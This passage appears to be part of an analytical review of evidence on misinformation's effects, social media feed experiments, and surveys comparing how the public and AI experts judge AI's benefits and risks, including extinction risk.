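The second claim is about causes. In *Misinformation is a symptom*, a commentary on the paper, other researchers agree that misinformation deserves attention but see it as a result of polarisation and mistrust. On this view, a man who distrusts doctors would refuse a vaccine anyway, and the rumour about autism only gives him a reason to cite. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* had already argued that a symptom can have effects of its own. If some of the people who refused the vaccine would have accepted it had the rumour not existed and everything else been the same, the rumour was one of the causes. Mistrust can also be a cause of the same refusals, so the two sides differ more in emphasis than in logic.

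There is some direct evidence that misinformation affects behaviour, but not much. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a study of 166 countries from 2000 to 2018. Where foreign disinformation on social media was one point higher on a five-point scale, average vaccination rates fell by about 2 percentage points from one year to the next. Another study found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood vaccination in Italy. But in a review of research on health misinformation, only 49 per cent of studies found a harmful effect on beliefs, attitudes or intentions, and few measured behaviour.

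These findings are good evidence that misinformation sometimes changes behaviour. They are consistent with low average exposure, because a small group of people who refuse vaccines can be enough to start an outbreak if they live in the same town.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Newer experiments have weakened the argument about algorithms more than the argument about exposure. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in some of their opinions and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. People who switched the other way hardly changed.

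The researchers explain this asymmetry by saying that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off. If that is right, the earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram could not have ruled out such an effect, because it only took ranking away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. Budak and colleagues had relied on that experiment, although they said a longer one might give a different result. The X experiment has limits too. It involved one platform under one owner, it detected no effect on which party people supported, and a change of opinion about inflation or immigration is not a false belief.

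Other researchers have changed feeds without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that rearrange posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this for ten days with 1,256 users of X. Showing people fewer posts that were hostile to the other party or to democracy made them feel less hostile themselves, and showing them more had the opposite effect.

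The largest such test lasted six months, around the 2024 presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. For example, one alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added articles from 95 credible news sources. Participants rated their feelings towards each party on a 100-point thermometer. Across all five alternatives, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this small reduction reverses about two and a half years of growth.

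The alternative feeds had no overall effect on how much people knew about the news. Only one of the five was designed to increase knowledge, and the main analysis pooled them all, so this result doesn't show that better sources teach people nothing. Stray and colleagues had chosen to add good content partly because most users see so little misinformation that removing it might not achieve much, a point on which they agree with Budak and colleagues.

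Removing content that seems bad for everybody can even backfire. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen desktop users for six weeks. These users' symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations. The result needs repeating, because the study had only 664 participants and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in their larger experiment. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the content users call bad for the world is also what makes them unwell.

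### Fakes made with AI

Most of the exposure figures in the *Nature* review date from 2016 to 2023, before AI made convincing fake videos easy to make. Budak and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to early deepfakes. One study had found 31 of them on YouTube with more than 500,000 views each. Even much larger view counts can be a tiny share of a platform's total. The 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the US in early 2023 had 776 million views combined, but made up only 0.04 per cent of views on the platform that quarter.

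Cheaper tools increase the number of fakes, but people still have limited time to watch them, so exposure need not rise in proportion. However, the share of attention that fakes receive is a poor measure of some of the harm. A cloned voice can persuade a grandmother to transfer her savings even if nobody else hears it, and a fake nude image can humiliate a student even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. These victims know what has happened to them. On Reddit, people complained about deepfakes more often than about political disinformation. Concern about AI fakes may therefore include more personal experience than concern about false news does.

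Fear of fakes can also do harm. Altay and Acerbi cite an experiment in which alarming stories about deepfakes made people more sceptical of real videos as well as fake ones.

### Experts also answer for other people

Officials and business leaders share the public's concern. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks misinformation and disinformation second among global risks over the next two years and fourth over the next ten. The year before, they ranked first over two years in a survey of more than 900 people, whom IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon* describes as "experts, policymakers, and industry leaders". The EU's regulators include election disinformation among the main risks, though they don't rank them.

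The Forum's rankings, like opinion poll results, depend on the format of the question. When respondents had to choose the single top risk for 2026, misinformation came fifth, with 7 per cent (roughly 90 of over 1,300 people).

The high rank that the Forum's respondents give misinformation does not independently confirm the public's fears. Finance ministers and chief executives know no more than anyone else about what strangers believe, and they read many of the same news stories about fake news. Presumably few of them think they have been fooled themselves. Researchers like Budak and Ecker do have data on exposure and behaviour, but they disagree with each other. The clearest division over misinformation is therefore among specialists, while the public and the Forum's respondents agree.

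When people rank misinformation as a danger to society, they have to guess at least how much of it others see, how easily others believe it, and how much damage follows. Two people can give it the same rank, one because she thinks nearly everyone is mildly deceived and the other because she fears a few violent extremists. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 43 per cent of participants worried more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. This can be reasonable, since many of them may care about other people. But their knowledge of those people is mostly second-hand, unlike the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge of their sheep.

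A pollster could separate some of these guesses with two extra questions. The first would ask whether, in the past year, the respondent had believed something online that later turned out to be false. The second would ask how many out of 100 adults would say yes to the first. If 30 per cent said yes and the average guess was 70, people would be overestimating by 40 points how many others admit to having been misled. The share of people actually misled would be higher than 30 per cent, because some respondents would not admit it and others would not have found out yet.

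## What happens when the public and AI experts answer the same questions

Most comparisons of lay and expert concerns set survey answers from one group beside reports written by the other, so a difference in the questions can look like a difference of opinion. A few research teams have avoided this by asking both groups the same questions. Their surveys are about AI in general and cover bias, false information and jobs, but include little about addictive feeds or hidden posts. The experts are usually much more optimistic about AI than the public, but not about every harm.

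### Pew's two surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys from 2024. For one, Pew questioned 5,410 American adults from a panel that it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. For the other, it listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, looked up their email addresses, and got answers from 1,013 people who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Pew could not weight the experts' answers because nobody has reliable figures on the make-up of the whole profession, so the results represent only the experts who replied.

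| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally rather than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
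| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that regulation will be too lax than too strict | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
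| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

("Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.)

The public and AI experts differ most on personal benefit, jobs and the economy. They hardly differ on inaccurate information and bias, and both groups doubt that companies or the government will keep AI in check.

Summaries of these surveys tend to leave out the agreement. Wiblin, a podcaster who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about the results, describes the gap between the public and AI insiders as "night and day". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, concludes that the two groups "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future" apart from elections and personal relationships, where both expect damage. These descriptions fit the questions about AI's benefits but not those about specific harms or regulation. The report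 also words its two exceptions loosely. Few people in either group expected AI to be good for elections, but that doesn't mean they expected harm, and 22 per cent of experts expected a positive effect on relationships, compared with 7 per cent of the public.

A third of the public were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9 per cent of experts. But among people who took a side, 36 per cent of the public and 84 per cent of experts expected a benefit, so uncertainty explains very little of the gap between the two groups.

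The public is not always the more pessimistic group, either. Sixty-two per cent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, against 33 per cent of the public. The experts probably had more faith in self-driving vehicles. According to the Pew Research Center, 51 per cent of them thought the AI of 2024 could already drive people around better than a human driver, compared with 19 per cent of the public.

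The share of the public who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life hardly changed between August 2024 and June 2026, going from 51 to 52 per cent (Pew Research Center, 2026). Among experts, it was 15 per cent in 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so experts may have changed their minds more than the public has.

### Seventy-one scenarios

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) used a version of Slovic's method to examine how each group weighs risks against benefits. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, ranging from "creates many jobs" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and value (how positive or negative the development would be if it came true).

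The public sample was 1,100 people from a German survey panel. To find experts, the researchers contacted about 450 AI researchers, some of them from their own networks, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. They kept 119 responses. Participants in the expert sample needed only basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field, and 62 of the 119 did not call themselves experts.

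On a scale from −100 to 100, the average ratings were:

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Value | −4 | −20 |

One step on the original six-point scale equals 40 points here, so the groups differ by about half a step at most. The experts were less negative than the public, but they were not enthusiastic.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a method that finds the formula that best predicts one rating from others. With all ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the formulas were

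experts: value ≈ −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value ≈ −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts give benefit about 3.2 times as much weight as risk, and the public gives it about 1.9 times as much. The paper concludes that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does. The difference between the two risk weights is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real.

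But this difference does not explain why the experts think better of AI. If the public's average ratings of risk and benefit go into the experts' formula, the result is

−0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) ≈ −0.20

which is the value the public actually gave. With the experts' ratings in the public's formula, the result is about zero, slightly better than the experts' own −0.04. The two groups value AI differently because they disagree about how risky and how useful it will be. The weights make practically no difference to the averages.

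The weights also depend on whether the analysis compares people or scenarios. The formulas above compare people, and show whether those who see more risk in AI value it less. An appendix to the paper compares scenarios, and shows whether the riskier ones get lower values. In that comparison, the risk weights are almost equal, at −0.483 for the experts and −0.504 for the public.

The ratings of single scenarios are more revealing than the averages, although only about 25 experts rated each one, which gives the expert figures a margin of error of roughly 25 points:

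| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 | −59 | −33 |
| controls what messages we receive | 65 | 52 | 65 | 56 | −40 | −41 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 | −92 | −66 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 | 3 | −34 |
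| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 | 39 | −15 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 | −81 | −43 |

The experts were far more convinced than the public that AI will favour some groups of people over others. Experts and the public nearly agreed about AI that controls what messages people receive, the scenario most like a recommendation algorithm. They disagreed sharply about how bad job losses would be. Both considered job losses risky, and the experts thought them at least as likely as the public did, but the public saw them as clearly negative and the experts as neutral.

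The paper's text reverses some of these results. It reports that the public felt more negative than the experts about AI destroying humanity, dividing society or seeing humans as a threat, but its table shows that the experts gave all three much lower (more negative) values.

Brauner and colleagues also suggest that the experts judged in a more nuanced way, because their ratings varied more from one scenario to the next. But the difference could also be due to chance, since averages over 25 experts vary more than averages over 230 members of the public. Some members of the public may also have clicked through the survey without much thought, which would pull their averages towards the middle. The public gave the destruction of humanity an average value of −43 on a scale that went down to −100, which is hard to explain otherwise.

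### Consent, and what comes next

Some disagreements are about what companies should be allowed to do. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. Ninety per cent of 212 members of the public were against it, as were 64 per cent of 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry. Four per cent of the public were in favour, compared with 31 per cent of the practitioners.

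Loakman and Lin present this as a result about copyrighted work, but their question did not mention copyright. Some respondents may have been thinking of novelists who deserve payment, and others of their own holiday photos.

The two researchers recruited participants in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap, a website where people fill in each other's questionnaires. Most participants were European, and over half were born between 1981 and 1996. The researchers' criticism of Pew for relying on members of a survey panel is unfair, because a panel recruited at random is much better evidence about the public than volunteers from Reddit.

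Both groups in Loakman and Lin's survey were also more pessimistic than Pew's. Among the public, 83 per cent thought AI's present effect on society was negative, as did 46 per cent of the practitioners. Only 10 per cent of the public and 33 per cent of the practitioners expected a good effect in the long term, compared with 17 and 56 per cent in Pew's survey. Experts were more optimistic than the public in both surveys, but on the long-term question the two sets of experts differed by 23 percentage points, as much as Loakman and Lin's practitioners differed from the public.

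Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. The sample sizes were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The groups held similar views of what AI could already do in August 2026, but differed about the years ahead and about how much time AI saves:

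| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The last row suggests why people who agree about AI's present abilities can expect such different futures. Someone who has watched a day's work shrink to an hour or two will more easily imagine the rest of the job shrinking too. When the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's answers implied that US output would grow by 5.4 per cent in 2030, while the median employee's answers implied 17.1 per cent. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that difference.

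In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups disagree about AI's capabilities rather than about how the labour market works. If they are right, persuading the public to share the views of Anthropic's staff about the technology would make people more worried about jobs. Pew's results might suggest the opposite, since its experts were less worried about jobs than the public.

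Staff chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, so their optimism about the technology is unsurprising, but independent experts tend to be optimistic too. Stanford HAI reports 68 forecasts by a Forecasting Research Institute panel, in which the experts consistently predicted faster progress than the public did.

### Which experts?

Whether experts and the public agree about AI companies depends on which experts are surveyed. In Pew's sample, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59 per cent. Among experts at private companies, the figure was 39 per cent, 20 points below the public's.

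Men and women in the field differ even more. Sixty-three per cent of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 per cent of female experts, and the women were considerably more worried about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information. Half of the men and 27 per cent of the women thought that the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well.

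Pew could not compare experts by race because too few Black and Hispanic experts replied, so it interviewed some of them. One Black expert expected that when technology starts to replace workers, "it's always going to affect those underrepresented groups first."

None of these surveys reports separately on fairness researchers, who study discrimination by algorithms, or on AI safety researchers, who study how AI could escape human control. Pew's 55 per cent for bias therefore combines answers from people who study discrimination and people who may never have had to think about it. Researchers who write about algorithmic harms would probably put bias higher than Pew's sample did, judging by the emphasis on unequal treatment in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy.

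Extinction divides specialists most. In 2023, a survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite the results from the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. The median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2. At least half of the researchers therefore answered 5 per cent or less, and for the mean to be so much higher, the more worried half must have averaged at least

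(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 27 per cent

The median researcher's view therefore says little about the views of the field.

Some well-known specialists are among the most worried about AI. Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes most people as finding AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it worry that it could destroy humanity. Brauner's academics, by contrast, thought the destruction of humanity much less likely than the German public did.

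Kestin and Soares also surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares gave a talk and Kestin raised counterarguments in the discussion that followed. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The increase looks large partly because respondents chose from seven ranges and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. Sixty-one per cent did not change their answer, and the mean rose by only about six points.

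The difference between 5 and 50 per cent does not measure a gap between experts and the public, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who had not made that choice, worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which the 2023 survey had not done. Of the ten audience members who considered themselves experts, none raised their estimate after the talk and two lowered it, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

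### Four explanations of the gap

Experts might be more optimistic because they know more, because they want different things, because they stand to gain, or because of how researchers recruit them. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Well-informed members of the public answer like experts, and people worry less as they learn more |
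| Values | The groups agree about what will happen and how risky it is, but disagree about whether it is good |
| Gains and costs | The gap is wide where AI rewards experts at other people's expense, and narrow where both groups are exposed |
| Selection of the sample | The gap changes size or direction with the kind of expert and the method of recruitment |

**Knowledge.** The deficit model predicts that people who know more will worry less, and the evidence here mostly doesn't support it. Thirty per cent of Loakman and Lin's public sample worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. In the Clearer Thinking survey, self-rated knowledge had no link with concern. In Anthropic's survey of the American public, worry about job loss rose with education, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their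 independent*. At Harvard, 60 per cent of the people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments for extinction risk raised their estimates after learning more, and none lowered them, though they had heard mainly one side.

Knowledge is a better explanation for particular answers. It would explain the experts' views on truck drivers, and their greater certainty that criminals will misuse AI and that it will favour some groups. In these cases, knowing more makes people more worried. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a separate analysis of Brauner's German public sample, found that differences by age and gender shrink among people who are more "ready" for AI. But readiness can include attitude as well as skill, so this is weak evidence that knowledge itself matters.

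A difference in values closely fits the ratings of "destroys many jobs". The public and the experts saw similar risk but judged the outcome differently, perhaps because some experts regard the end of much paid work as progress. The dispute about training data is also largely about what companies owe to the people whose posts and videos they use. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36 per cent thought that it would free them to find greater purpose. Facts alone won't settle that question, because people want different things from work.

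Across all 71 scenarios, however, the groups rated risk and benefit differently, and those ratings accounted for the whole gap in value. This is evidence against values as the main explanation, but weaker evidence than it seems, because a rating of benefit can contain a value judgement. The German public rated the benefit of AI that creates valuable works of art at −38, and the experts at 4. The two groups may well have agreed about what the software could do but disagreed about whether anyone needs it.

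**Gains and losses.** Pew's results best fit the explanation that experts and the public differ because they stand to gain or lose different things from AI. The gap between the two groups is 52 points on personal benefit and 50 on how people do their jobs, but only four on inaccurate information, which can mislead experts as easily as anyone else. Company employees trust AI companies more than academics do. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may have a conflict of interest over training data, because free data helps their research and careers while the people who made it get nothing. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of over 7,300 adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. Someone who believes this could reasonably conclude that other people will get the money.

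The explanation doesn't fit some other findings. Experts were as concerned as the public about bias, even though most of them were men and both groups thought AI designers represent men's views better than women's. Experts were less concerned about the loss of human connection, although they presumably need it as much as other people do. And Anthropic's staff, who have a great deal to gain from AI, expect it to take over far more of their own work than other Americans expect of theirs. They may be confident that they will be wealthy by then, but the survey's main findings don't cover that.

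The size of the gap depends on whom researchers recruit. Whether a gap in trust appears depends on whether the experts work for companies or universities, and some samples of experts worry more than the public about extinction while others worry less. Rowe and Wright found in older research that social differences between the samples can also be mistaken for an effect of expertise. Pew's percentages imply that about three quarters of its experts were men. If half had been women, and men and women had answered as they did, the share expecting AI to be good for the country would have fallen from 56 to about 50 per cent, still about three times the public's 17 per cent. Women in the expert sample were also more positive than men in the public, by 36 to 22 per cent, so the mix of men and women explains only a small part of the gap.

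Self-selection is harder to rule out. People who expect AI to do harm may avoid careers in it, and some who do work in it may have ignored Pew's email. If they ignored the email, the survey would overstate experts' optimism. If they avoided the careers, the survey could still accurately describe a largely optimistic profession, but the optimists would have held that view before they became experts, so their optimism would not be evidence that learning about AI gives people reason to worry less.
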